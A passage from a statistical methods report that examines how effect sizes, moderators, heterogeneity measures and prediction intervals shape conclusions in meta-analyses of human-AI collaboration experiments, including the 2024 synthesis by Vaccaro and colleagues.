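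| Items per person | Spread from luck (points) | Total spread (points) | g for a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 0.93 |

By the usual conventions, 0.39 is between small and medium and 0.93 is large, although the benefit is the same. Recruiting more people would not remove this difference. An experiment with 10,000 people and 15 items each would give a very precise estimate of 0.39, and a random-effects model would treat its distance from 0.93 as a real difference between studies.

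The 2024 synthesis includes experiments at both extremes, so the number of items affects its effect sizes as well as its weights. Vaccaro and colleagues did not code this number as a moderator, so their results can't show how much it matters. The number of items probably explains only a small part of the variation. If half of all experiments used 15 items and half used 500, the variance in g from this difference would be 0.07 in this example, compared with the 0.40 they estimated for augmentation.

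Reviewers can correct for this by dividing g by the square root of the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reliability is 15% in the 15-item case and 86% in the 500-item case, and the correction brings both effects back to 1.0. Reviewers need either the reliability or the item-level data from every experiment to make this correction.

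Who a study recruits also changes its effect size. A 5-point gain gives g = 1.0 if participants' measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, but g = 0.5 in a more mixed group with a standard deviation of 10. An AI tool that adds the same number of points for specialists and crowdworkers could therefore seem twice as effective for specialists only because their scores vary less.

### The AI-alone arm may have no spread at all

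In the supplement to their 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues calculate the standard deviation the same way for all three arms. They average performance over the items each participant saw, then measure how much these averages vary across participants. This works for the AI if participants see different items, because the AI does better on some sets than on others. It fails if everyone sees the same items or the researchers hold the AI's accuracy constant across participants. In the hotel and bird experiments, the AI was right on 22 of 30 items for every participant, so its standard deviation across participants is zero.

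Reviewers then need a convention for the AI's standard deviation and sample size. The supplement's section on calculating effect sizes explains the sign of g and what counts as a small or large value, but gives no rule for a fixed model. For AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent extract the AI's mean and standard deviation where papers reported them, but they also state no rule. The data and code for the 2024 synthesis are public, so other researchers could check how the team handled each experiment.

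The choice makes a difference. In the hotel experiment, people working with AI scored 69% and the AI alone scored 73%. The table assumes that 25 people worked with the AI and uses an invented standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Convention for the AI-alone arm | g | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same standard deviation as the people, sample size 25 | −0.39 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation of zero, sample size 25 | −0.56 | 0.29 |
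| People's standard deviation, sample size 1 | −0.39 | 1.02 |
| People's standard deviation, AI score treated as a known constant | −0.39 | 0.21 |

A standard deviation of zero is the hardest choice to defend because it halves the pooled variance, which makes every standardized gap between the combination and the AI about 41% larger for a reason unrelated to performance. The sample size matters less in practice. A fixed-effect model would give the last row 24 times the weight of the third, but a random-effects model would give it less than twice the weight, assuming the between-study variance of 1.19 in the 2024 synergy data.

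Treating the AI's score as a constant makes sense if the question is about these 30 reviews. If the question is about hotel reviews in general, the AI's score of 73% is an estimate with a standard error of about 8 points, and adding participants who judge the same 30 reviews won't reduce that error.

The convention for the AI arms' standard deviation could change the size of the main synergy result, but not its sign. The 2024 supplement gives estimates of −0.53 for the 249 comparisons in which the AI was the better partner and 0.39 for the 121 in which people were. Their average, weighted by number of comparisons, is −0.23, the same as the full model. If the team used a standard deviation of zero for every AI arm, switching to the people's standard deviation would change −0.53 to −0.37 and the overall figure to about −0.12. If they used the people's standard deviation throughout, switching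 to zero would change the overall figure to about −0.38. These are outer limits, since some AI arms in the data probably have a real spread. At −0.12, an interval as wide as the published one would include zero.

The supplement's results may reflect this problem. The estimated variance of true effects is 0.40 when the baseline is always people alone and 4.25 when it is always the AI alone. The gap between the human-AI combination and the AI alone may really vary that much from task to task, but very small standard deviations in the AI arms would produce the same pattern.

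With generative AI, researchers can run the model many times and calculate a standard deviation across its outputs, which they can change through the model's settings. This standard deviation is reasonably comparable to the human arm's if each person writes one story and the AI writes fifty, but less so if each person's score is an average over many items.

### Testing the same people twice

Some experiments have different people work with and without the AI (between-person designs), and others have the same people do both (within-person designs). In the 2024 data, augmentation was 0.74 (0.60 to 0.88) in the 198 effect sizes from within-person designs and 0.52 (0.38 to 0.67) in the 172 from between-person designs, a significant difference (p = 0.029).

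One possible reason is the denominator. With paired data, a reviewer can divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's scores, *s*, or by the standard deviation of each person's change. If *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores, the second is

$$s_{\text{change}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If *s* is 10 points and *r* is 0.8, people's changes have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. A 5-point gain then gives an effect size of 0.50 when divided by *s* and 0.79 when divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Only the 0.50 is comparable with a between-person experiment. If *r* were about 0.75, switching denominators would be enough to turn 0.52 into 0.74. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the standard deviation of each arm, which suggests that they divided by *s*, but the paper and supplement don't give the formula.

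The difference could also be real. In some within-person experiments, people judge a case alone and then judge it again with the AI's advice, so part of the gain may come from a second look. The two designs may also involve different kinds of participants and tasks.

The correlation affects the weights too. At *r* = 0.8, the average gain has only a fifth of the variance it would have with separate groups of the same size. Reviewers who treat paired data as independent therefore give paired experiments too little weight. They need the correlation to correct this, and many papers don't report it.

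### Ceiling effects

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and this limit can distort g in either direction. If people already score 97% alone, even a perfect assistant can add only 3 points, so a useful tool can seem ineffective on an easy test. But scores also bunch together near the top, which reduces the standard deviation and inflates g. Suppose that everyone is equally able and judges 30 items, so their scores differ only by chance. A rise from 70% to 75% then gives a g of about 0.6, while a rise from 94% to 99% gives 1.5.

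The ceiling particularly affects synergy, because synergy is measured against the better of the human alone and the AI alone. When the AI alone scores 98%, the combination can gain at most 2 percentage points but can lose far more. Experiments with very accurate AI will therefore tend to lower the average, even if people help as often as they do harm.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that accuracy usually gets harder to improve as it approaches 100%, and suggest a nonlinear scale that gives more weight to gains near 100%. Whether those gains should count for more depends on the task. Going from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine out of ten remaining errors, which matters a great deal in aviation but hardly at all in sorting beer reviews.

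### Other ways to measure the difference

In 2022, Andres Campero and colleagues proposed a ratio of means in *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, the draft that became the 2024 synthesis. They divided the human-AI combination's score by the score of the better partner alone. The next table applies this ratio and three alternatives to the bird and hotel experiments and to two others from the draft, in which people classified endoscopic images and edited food ingredients. The odds ratios are calculated from rounded scores, so they can differ slightly from published ones.

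| Experiment | Better partner | Together | Points | Ratio of means | Odds ratio | Share of achievable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 81% | 90% | +9 | 1.11 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Endoscopic images (sensitivity) | 93% | 96% | +3 | 1.03 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 69% | −4 | 0.95 | 0.8 | −15% |
| Food ingredients | 75% | 35% | −40 | 0.47 | 0.2 | −160% |

The same combinations beat the better partner on all four measures, but by different amounts. The bird result is three times as large as the endoscopy result when both are in percentage points, but the two are about equal when expressed as a share of the achievable gain. An average over many experiments can therefore depend on the measure, and could even change sign.

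The **percentage-point difference** is the easiest measure to understand, and the number of items doesn't change its expected value. It also avoids the problem of the AI's standard deviation, except when calculating the weights. But it requires every study to use the same kind of score, so it can't combine accuracy with completion time. It also treats a rise from 50% to 55% as equal to one from 94% to 99%.

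The ratio of means works for any score with a true zero, and reviewers can calculate it when a paper reports no standard deviations. It is also intuitive enough that reviewers can ask people to guess it. In a survey for the draft, 49 researchers in the field gave a median guess of 1.2 for the average ratio. The actual average over 79 results was 0.96.

The ratio's main weakness is that it depends on arbitrary choices of scale. A rise from 2 to 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 is a ratio of 1.5, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the ratio would be 2. In the bird experiment, accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.11, while errors fell by almost half. Without standard deviations, reviewers also can't weight studies by their precision. The draft used a plain average, partly because most papers lacked the necessary data and partly because the team thought a weighted average would be like averaging the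 weight of all animals on earth.

The team dropped the ratio after peer review, but the reviewers' comments give little reason to prefer g. One reviewer's objection about rare errors applies to both measures. In the peer review file from Nature Human Behaviour, another reviewer called the ratio "straightforward and elegant", and a third advised giving it less prominence. The researchers replied that they would use the more common measure.

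An **odds ratio** compares the odds of being right in two arms. The odds are the proportion right divided by the proportion wrong, so 90% accuracy is odds of 9 to 1. The draft's adjustment for scores with an upper limit turns the ratio of means into an odds ratio, which counts gains near 100% as larger. It also doesn't matter whether researchers count successes or errors, because switching only inverts the ratio. However, the odds ratio requires outcomes that are either right or wrong, and it breaks down when an arm scores exactly 0% or 100%. Readers can also easily mistake an odds ratio of 2 for twice the accuracy.

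The **share of the achievable gain** divides the gain by the distance between the baseline and the best possible score. It is easy to explain, but the best possible score may be unknown, because some cases can't be decided from the information given. Guo and colleagues use the score that a perfectly rational decision-maker could reach with that information. The measure also becomes unstable when the baseline is near the maximum, and losses have no natural limit, as the −160% for food ingredients shows.

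Reviewers can report more than one measure, since no single measure works for all the experiments. In the 2024 synthesis, 315 of the 370 effect sizes measure accuracy on decision tasks, so a second analysis in percentage points could cover 85% of the data. It would show whether the loss relative to the human or AI alone, whichever is better, is 1 point or 10. A manager can't tell that from a standardized effect size of −0.23.

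## Relative accuracy of person and AI as a moderator

The negative synergy estimate in the 2024 synthesis is an average over two groups of results that point in opposite directions. Vaccaro and colleagues split the effect sizes by whether the people or the AI did better alone:

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
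| AI | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |

The relative accuracy of person and AI separated the synergy results more sharply than any other moderator in the 2024 synthesis. Its F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the noise, was 81.8. The next largest was 15.2, for the type of data in the task. The researchers had not pre-registered this moderator, but a difference this large is unlikely to result only from testing many moderators.

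When people outperform the AI, synergy and augmentation are the same measure, because both compare the human-AI combination with people alone. The two estimates in the top row, 0.46 and 0.40, therefore come from the same 121 effect sizes and differ only because each meta-regression weights them differently. When the researchers analysed this group separately, both estimates were 0.39.

In AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues again found more augmentation where the AI alone outperformed people alone (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was mainly in decision tasks, so the effect of relative accuracy is hard to separate from the effect of task type. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the moderator analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of features they tested.

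The new result also casts some doubt on the positive half of the 2024 finding. Where people alone outperformed generative AI alone, combining the two did not improve much on people alone. Augmentation and synergy are the same in that group, so synergy was not large either.

### Why the sign might change

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That is plausible, but the sign of the effect can change even if everyone judges the AI's advice equally well.

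Suppose that a task has two options, that one partner is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, and that their errors are independent. People answer first and then see the AI's answer. If the two disagree, people switch to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. (This example and the later ones are calculations made for illustration, unless the text names a source.)

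| | Person 60%, AI 80% | Person 80%, AI 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48% | 48% |
| Only the AI right | 32% | 12% |
| Only the person right | 12% | 32% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 8% |
| Combined score | 48 + 0.6 × 32 + 0.8 × 12 = 76.8% | 48 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.8 × 32 = 80.8% |
| Augmentation | +16.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Synergy | −3.2 points | +0.8 points |

Although people treat advice the same way in both columns, the example reproduces both 2024 patterns. Synergy changes sign, and augmentation is larger when the AI is more accurate than the person. The second pattern is unsurprising. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies found a benefit over people alone mainly because the AI was more accurate, so people could have gained by always following it.

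To see where the change of sign comes from, let *a* be the share of cases where only the AI is right and *b* the share where only the person is. Let *s* be how often people switch when the AI is right, and *f* how often they switch when it is wrong. Then

$$\text{together} - \text{person} = sa - fb, \qquad \text{together} - \text{AI} = (1-f)b - (1-s)a$$

In the example, people favour their own answers, rejecting 40% of the good advice but accepting only 20% of the bad. This causes more errors when the AI is usually right in a disagreement than when the person is. If people instead accepted 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, the two combined scores would swap and synergy would appear only with the better AI. We would therefore expect the 2024 pattern if people in most experiments gave the AI's advice too little weight.

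The hotel and bird experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues use to illustrate their hypothesis, allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. Suppose that errors were independent and that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 52% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. People with AI would then score 69% on hotel reviews, which matches the measured score. The same rates would give 84% on bird images, 3 points above people alone, but the measured score was 90%. Identical behaviour could therefore explain the change from a loss to a gain but, at these rates, only a third of the gain's size. The rest may be due to better judgement, as the researchers suggest, or to chance, since the estimate of the gain is imprecise. A proper test would need data on how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

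### Shared errors limit what a combination can gain

When the person and the AI are both wrong in a two-option task, they give the same answer, so nothing prompts the person to reconsider. A person who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can't score more than 100% minus the share of cases where both are wrong. In the example, that maximum is 92%.

Assuming that the person and the AI make independent errors is optimistic, because some cases are hard for both. The next table uses the same accuracies and switching rates as the example and changes only how often both are wrong on the same case.

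| Both wrong | Ceiling | Combined score, AI better | Combined score, person better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (independent errors) | 92% | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| 14% | 86% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| 20% (the most possible) | 80% | 72.0% | 76.0% |

At 14%, the combination does worse than the better partner in both columns, although perfect switching between partners could still gain up to 6 points. At 20%, the weaker partner is wrong on every case that the better partner gets wrong, so even perfect switching can't produce synergy. An AI's reasoning might still help a person notice that both answers are wrong.

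Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, explained more generally when a combination can beat both partners. They divided cases into types and gave each partner an error rate, or "loss", for each type. They assumed that the combination's loss on any one type lies between the person's and the AI's. The combination's average loss can still be lower than either partner's if the person relies on the AI for some types and on their own judgement for others.

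Their worked example has two equally common types of patient. In every scenario, the doctor's average loss is 0.75 and the AI's is 0.50:

| Scenario | Doctor's loss by type | AI's loss by type | Weight on doctor by type | Combined average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

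In scenario 1, the doctor relies on the wrong partner for each type, and the combination does worse than either partner alone. In scenario 2, the weights are correct, but the combination still does worse than the AI alone. In scenario 3, the weights are the same as in scenario 2, but the combination achieves synergy because the partners' strengths differ more. Knowing which partner is better on average is therefore not enough to predict synergy.

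Under their assumption, the combination can't beat a partner who is at least as good as the other on every type of case. It also can't beat the better partner if the person gives the AI the same weight on every type, because the result is then a weighted average of the two partners. The switching example avoids this second limit because people put 40% of the weight on their own answer when only the AI is right and 80% when only they are right.

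Even when there is synergy on average, some groups can get worse results. In scenario 3, the doctor alone has a loss of 0.35 on the second type of patient, and the combination has a loss of 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever a combination beats both partners on average, at least one group does worse than with people alone.

### How similar the two partners' judgements are

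In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how far people and image classifiers make the same mistakes. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, which produced 28,997 classifications, and ran five neural networks on the same images. The correlation between a person's underlying confidence and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

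No one in this study saw any AI advice. A statistical model combined the two sets of answers, and the researchers asked whether a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Let *a*ₕ and *a*ₘ be how strongly the person's and the machine's confidence favours the correct label, and ρ the correlation between two partners. With the noise scaled to one, the condition is

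$$\frac{a_H^2+a_M^2-2\rho_{HM}a_Ha_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2} > \max\left(\frac{2a_H^2}{1+\rho_{HH}},\ \frac{2a_M^2}{1+\rho_{MM}}\right)$$

With correlations close to those Steyvers and colleagues measured (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for networks), the condition holds when *a*ₘ is between 0.79 and 1.39 times *a*ₕ. If people and networks were uncorrelated, the range would widen to 0.48–2.43. They therefore describe the band of accuracy differences in which mixed pairs do best as fairly narrow, and name correlation as the main limiting factor.

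That band does not apply to synergy as the two syntheses define it, because their baseline is a single partner. The left side of the condition is never smaller than *a*ₕ² or *a*ₘ², so in this model the mixed pair always does at least as well as either partner alone, however unequal they are. This holds because the model weights each answer optimally, based on each partner's past cases. When the combination in a real experiment does worse than the AI alone, the likely cause is how people used the advice, since an ideal user would at least have matched the AI.

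### Counting the same evidence twice

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways people fall short of this ideal. They may give the AI's evidence the wrong weight, or they may fail to notice that it overlaps with their own. The second error is called *correlation neglect*. For example, a radiologist who sees a shadow on a scan, and then an AI diagnosis based on the same shadow, may treat the two as independent opinions, although together they provide less information than independent opinions would. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same idea to split the benefit of assistance into the value of the AI's new information and a penalty for misusing it.

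In the model of Kong and colleagues, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β is the weight the person puts on the AI, with 1 meaning full trust. Each partner has a capability τ, which corresponds to an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the person ignores the overlap completely, the combination beats both partners only when the AI's capability lies between two thresholds:

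$$\frac{\beta+2\lambda-2}{\beta}\,\tau_H \;<\; \tau_A \;<\; \frac{2\beta-1+\sqrt{(2\beta-1)^2+8\beta\lambda}}{4\beta\lambda}\,\tau_H$$

If the AI's accuracy is below the lower threshold, the person would do better alone, and if it is above the upper threshold, the AI would do better alone. For a person who is 70% accurate and trusts the AI fully, an overlap of 50% allows synergy with any AI that is less than about 75% accurate. At an overlap of 90%, synergy requires an AI that is between about 68% and 71% accurate.

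The accuracy an AI needs to improve a person's results depends on how accurate the person is and how much new information the AI adds. Earlier research looked for one threshold that would apply everywhere. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed studies of diagnostic automation, such as alarms, and concluded that people did better without it when its reliability was below about 70%, a figure now mainly of historical interest. In the switching example, an AI that was right only 60% of the time still raised the score of people who were right 80% of the time.

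According to the MIT press release *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect performs worse than either partner would alone. In the theorem by Kong and colleagues, however, the person's capability is never below the lower threshold or above the upper one, so a person who completely neglects the overlap can do worse with AI than one of the partners would alone, but not worse than both.

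The researchers also applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker got either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b at random. In the 2,199 pairs of answers that the researchers analysed, people were right 61% of the time alone. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% of GPT-4o alone. With Llama they reached 79.5%, which was not distinguishable from the 78.7% of Llama alone.

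People used the two models in much the same way, and the researchers attribute about 93% of the difference in benefit to the models' capability (95% interval 68% to 148%). This supports the idea that the same behaviour can produce different outcomes, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence than a comparison across studies. But both models were more accurate than the workers, so the experiment can't show what happens when people are more accurate than the AI.

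The workers leaned towards their own answers, as in the switching example. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight and followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. It followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%. With Llama, however, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The researchers attribute this to the workers' ability to read and judge the model's reasoning, which the rule could not do. People's judgement about when to trust an AI can therefore improve results, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

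### When the same score defines the groups and the outcome

Some of the difference in augmentation between the two groups may be a statistical artefact. The person-alone score helps determine which partner counts as better, and reviewers also subtract it to calculate augmentation. Any chance error in that score therefore affects both the grouping and the augmentation estimate, a problem known as *mathematical coupling*.

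Suppose that people and the AI are both 70% accurate, that the AI's help makes no difference, and that each experiment has 25 different people per arm. In about half the experiments, the people working alone will score below 70% by chance. The reviewer classes these as "AI better", and they show a false augmentation of 0.16 on average. The other half, classed as "person better", show a false loss of 0.16 on average. Augmentation then appears 0.32 larger in the experiments classed as "AI better". The difference in the 2024 data was 0.34.

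Coupling probably explains much less of the real difference than this suggests, because the person and the AI in those experiments usually differed widely in accuracy. It also can't explain why synergy changes sign. In the example, synergy would be zero in the "AI better" group, where the baseline is the AI's score, and −0.16 in the "person better" group. In the 2024 data, synergy was higher in the "person better" group. Luck in the AI's score could lower synergy in the "AI better" group, but much of it cancels out when people see the same predictions on the same items.

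Medical researchers met this problem when they asked whether a treatment works better for patients at higher risk, because they often measured risk by the event rate in the untreated group, which is also part of the treatment effect. Sharp, Thompson and Altman warned that such analyses can lead to seriously flawed conclusions, and that even plotting the treated group's results against the control group's is usually open to bias. They preferred to relate the effect to patient characteristics measured at the start of each trial. The equivalent for human-AI experiments would be to measure people's accuracy in a separate pilot group, or to use their training or experience.

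Where no such measure exists, analysts can use models that allow for chance variation in the control group, such as those in *Investigating underlying risk as a source of heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (Thompson, Smith and Sharp, 1997). The regression in *Variation in baseline risk as an explanation of heterogeneity in meta-analysis* corrects its coefficients for sampling error. A later model by Sharp and Thompson can also estimate the level of risk at which a treatment changes from helpful to harmful, along with the standard error of that estimate.

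A similar analysis of human-AI experiments could estimate how far an AI's accuracy must exceed people's before the combination stops beating the better partner. The split in the 2024 synthesis can't provide this estimate because it groups an AI that is 1 point more accurate than people with one that is 30 points more accurate.

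## What a pooled average means when results vary widely

When the 2024 data are split by whether people or the AI did better alone, average synergy has opposite signs in the two groups, but results within each group still vary a great deal. The confidence interval around a pooled estimate describes how precisely reviewers have estimated the average, not how much results vary. It therefore usually narrows as experiments accumulate, even if their results differ widely.

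Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, compare two invented meta-analyses, each of ten studies of a blood-pressure drug. Both give an average effect of −0.33 with a confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.18. In the first, the studies differ only by chance, so the drug works equally well everywhere. In the second, the true effects differ, and the drug may do nothing in some settings. A doctor who saw only the average and its interval couldn't tell which situation applied. Riley and colleagues also checked 44 Cochrane reviews that used a random-effects model, and none correctly described the result as an average effect rather than one common effect.

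### Tau, I-squared and the prediction interval

Tau is the standard deviation of the true effects, in the same units as the effect size. If the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a tau of 0.2, about two-thirds of them lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

I-squared (I²) is the share of the observed variation that is not due to sampling error. Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson proposed it in 2002:

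$$I^2=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},\qquad \text{estimated as}\quad \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right)$$

Here *s*² is the sampling variance of a typical study, *k* is the number of studies, and *Q* is the statistic that the DerSimonian-Laird procedure starts from. In the example with three invented studies, Q was 8.0, so I² is (8 − 2)/8, or 75%.

I² is a proportion, so it can't show how large the differences between studies are. Larger studies have less sampling error, which raises I² even if the true effects vary exactly as much as before. The next table keeps tau at 0.2 and changes only the number of participants. (The calculations in this part are illustrations or estimates from published figures, except where a source is named.)

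| People per arm | Sampling variance | I² when tau is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.01 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 98% |

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) found the same pattern in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, where they simulated ever larger versions of the trials in a real meta-analysis. As the trials grew, I² rose rapidly to nearly 100%, while estimates of tau squared stayed the same on average. They recommend deciding whether to pool based on whether the differences between studies matter clinically. Many reviewers instead treat I² as high when it exceeds a cutoff such as 50%, but *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* finds no theoretical justification for this practice.

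A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is expected to fall. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed this formula:

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2+SE(\hat{\mu})^2}$$

The first term under the root is the variation in true effects, and the second is the uncertainty about their average. The multiplier *t*, which is close to 2 when there are many studies, allows for the uncertainty in tau. A confidence interval uses only the second term, so it can shrink towards zero width. A prediction interval can't become much narrower than two taus on each side of the average. With very few studies, it is too wide to be useful. For the three invented studies, it runs from −4.5 to 5.6.

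Riley and colleagues calculated prediction intervals for two published medical reviews. In one, antidepressants reduced fibromyalgia pain by 0.43 standard deviations on average, and the prediction interval ran from a reduction of 0.83 to one of 0.02, so the drugs should help in nearly all settings. In the other, inpatient rehabilitation multiplied older patients' odds of improving by 1.36 on average, but the prediction interval ran from 0.70 to 2.64, which includes settings where it makes patients worse. Only the prediction intervals showed this difference, since both confidence intervals excluded zero benefit and I² was similar, at 45% and 51%.

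### How much the human-AI results vary

I² is above 90% for all four main estimates in the two large syntheses, so sampling error explains very little of the variation. However, tau, not I², measures how much the true effects differ. The supplement to the 2024 synthesis gives tau squared, the variance of the true effects, as 1.19 for synergy and 0.40 for augmentation. The variance is about three times as large for synergy, although the two I² values are only four percentage points apart.

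Vaccaro and colleagues report neither tau nor a prediction interval in the AutoAnalysis paper, and the 2024 paper has no prediction intervals either. The last three columns below are therefore calculated for this report, and the AutoAnalysis values are rough. The table includes the share of true effects above zero because *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* suggests reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies with benefit or harm.

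| Estimate | Average (95% confidence interval) | I² | Tau | 95% prediction interval | True effects above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 93.8% | 0.63 | −0.6 to 1.9 | 84% |
| Synergy, 2024 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 97.7% | 1.09 | −2.4 to 1.9 | 42% |
| Augmentation, AutoAnalysis | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 92.9% | about 0.9 | −1.2 to 2.2 | about 70% |
| Synergy, AutoAnalysis | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 93.8% | about 0.6 | −1.6 to 0.9 | under a third |

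The average effect for synergy in the 2024 synthesis is clearly negative, yet about four in ten true effects would be positive. Similarly, the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 44% of the observed accuracy comparisons on decision tasks. The range from −2.4 to 1.9 includes very large losses and very large gains, so an organisation can learn almost nothing from it about what would happen in its own case. The augmentation result is more useful, since people would do better with AI than without it in about five out of six comparisons like those in the synthesis.

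These intervals are for a single comparison, such as one version of an assistant scored on one measure. Results also vary within an experiment. In the 2024 supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 50.2% of the observed variation in augmentation to differences between experiments and 43.6% to differences between results from the same experiment. For synergy, the shares are 73.8% and 23.9%. If tau squared covers both sources, as the published I² values suggest, the prediction interval for the average result of a new experiment is somewhat narrower, at −0.3 to 1.6 for augmentation and −2.1 to 1.7 for synergy.

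Knowing whether the AI or people perform better alone doesn't narrow the range for synergy much. The range is −2.8 to 1.7 where the AI was better alone and −1.0 to 1.8 where people were, so the two overlap for most of their length. Other study features may explain more of the variation.

For AutoAnalysis, tau has to be estimated from the confidence interval. The interval for synergy extends 0.17 on either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 0.085. If each of the 54 experiments counted equally, the standard deviation of their results would be 0.085 × √54, or about 0.6. This calculation ignores differences in weight and doesn't properly separate variation within experiments from variation between them. It gives a tau of 0.82 for the 2024 synergy data, where the published value is 1.09. If the estimate for AutoAnalysis is too low by the same proportion, the prediction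 interval would be −2.0 to 1.3, with about a third of true effects above zero.

### What can go wrong with a prediction interval

*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the formula assumes true effects follow a bell curve. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers usually make this assumption without convincing evidence. Without it, we can be certain only that at least 95% of true effects lie within 4.47 taus of the average, which for synergy in 2024 means between −5.1 and 4.6. The real distribution probably isn't a bell curve, because it mixes experiments where the AI was better than people with experiments where people were better, and because ceiling effects limit gains more than losses.

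A 95% prediction interval may also have the correct coverage only on average across many meta-analyses, because intervals that are too narrow can balance others that are too wide. A reader of one meta-analysis can't know which kind it has. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* therefore recommends caution even with methods whose average coverage is correct.

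A more serious problem for human-AI experiments is that tau includes differences unrelated to how useful the AI is. Riley and colleagues consider prediction intervals most appropriate when the studies have a low risk of bias, because biases that differ between studies also widen the interval. Hedges' g adds variation because it changes with the number of test items and with the standard deviation that reviewers use for the AI. The benefit in percentage points may therefore vary less than the range of −2.4 to 1.9 suggests.

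### Should reviewers report the average at all?

The complaint that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges is stronger when results vary this much. With a tau of 1.09, only about 7% of true effects would lie within 0.1 of the average of −0.23, so the average describes very few of them. Even Higgins and colleagues, who defend random-effects models, write that a single number cannot adequately summarise such varied effects.

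Defenders of the average reply that it describes a population of studies and can be useful even if those studies differ. Higgins and colleagues give the example of health-care providers, for whom the average effect of a treatment may be the most relevant figure. Similarly, a government that planned to give AI assistants to hundreds of different offices might accept losses in some of them if the average gain was large enough.

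But nobody drew the experiments at random from a population. In classical statistics, the random-effects model treats the true effects as draws from an imaginary "universe" of similar effects. Higgins and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the studies themselves are a sample, because scientists design each study in response to earlier ones. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that the tasks, processes and participants researchers chose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. The government in the example would need the average for its own offices, which could be quite different from the pooled average.

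The choice of experiments could even determine whether the pooled average is positive or negative. In the 2024 comparisons, the average effect was 0.39 when people were better than the AI and −0.53 when the AI was better. People were better in 33% of the comparisons. If researchers had chosen tasks so that people were better in 58%, the two averages would have cancelled out, even with people using the AI in the same way.

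Higgins and colleagues prefer a justification for the random-effects model that doesn't depend on sampling. A reviewer only has to judge the effects to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they probably differ but nothing known beforehand indicates which will be larger. This judgement fails if the reviewer already knows that some feature of a study matters, as the relative accuracy of the human and the AI does in these experiments. Exchangeability is easier to defend separately for experiments where the AI is more accurate and experiments where people are, so the group averages are better justified than the overall average of −0.23.

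The overall average still has some value as a description of published experiments, and it can correct a mistaken general belief. The researchers surveyed for the 2022 draft expected human-AI combinations to beat the better partner on average. Even without a random sample of all possible experiments, the pooled average is enough to show that they were too optimistic about their field's own results.

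The average is a poor substitute for an organisation's own test. Suppose that a company runs a pilot with all three arms and gets a result *y*. According to Higgins and colleagues, the best estimate for an individual study combines its own result with the average across studies:

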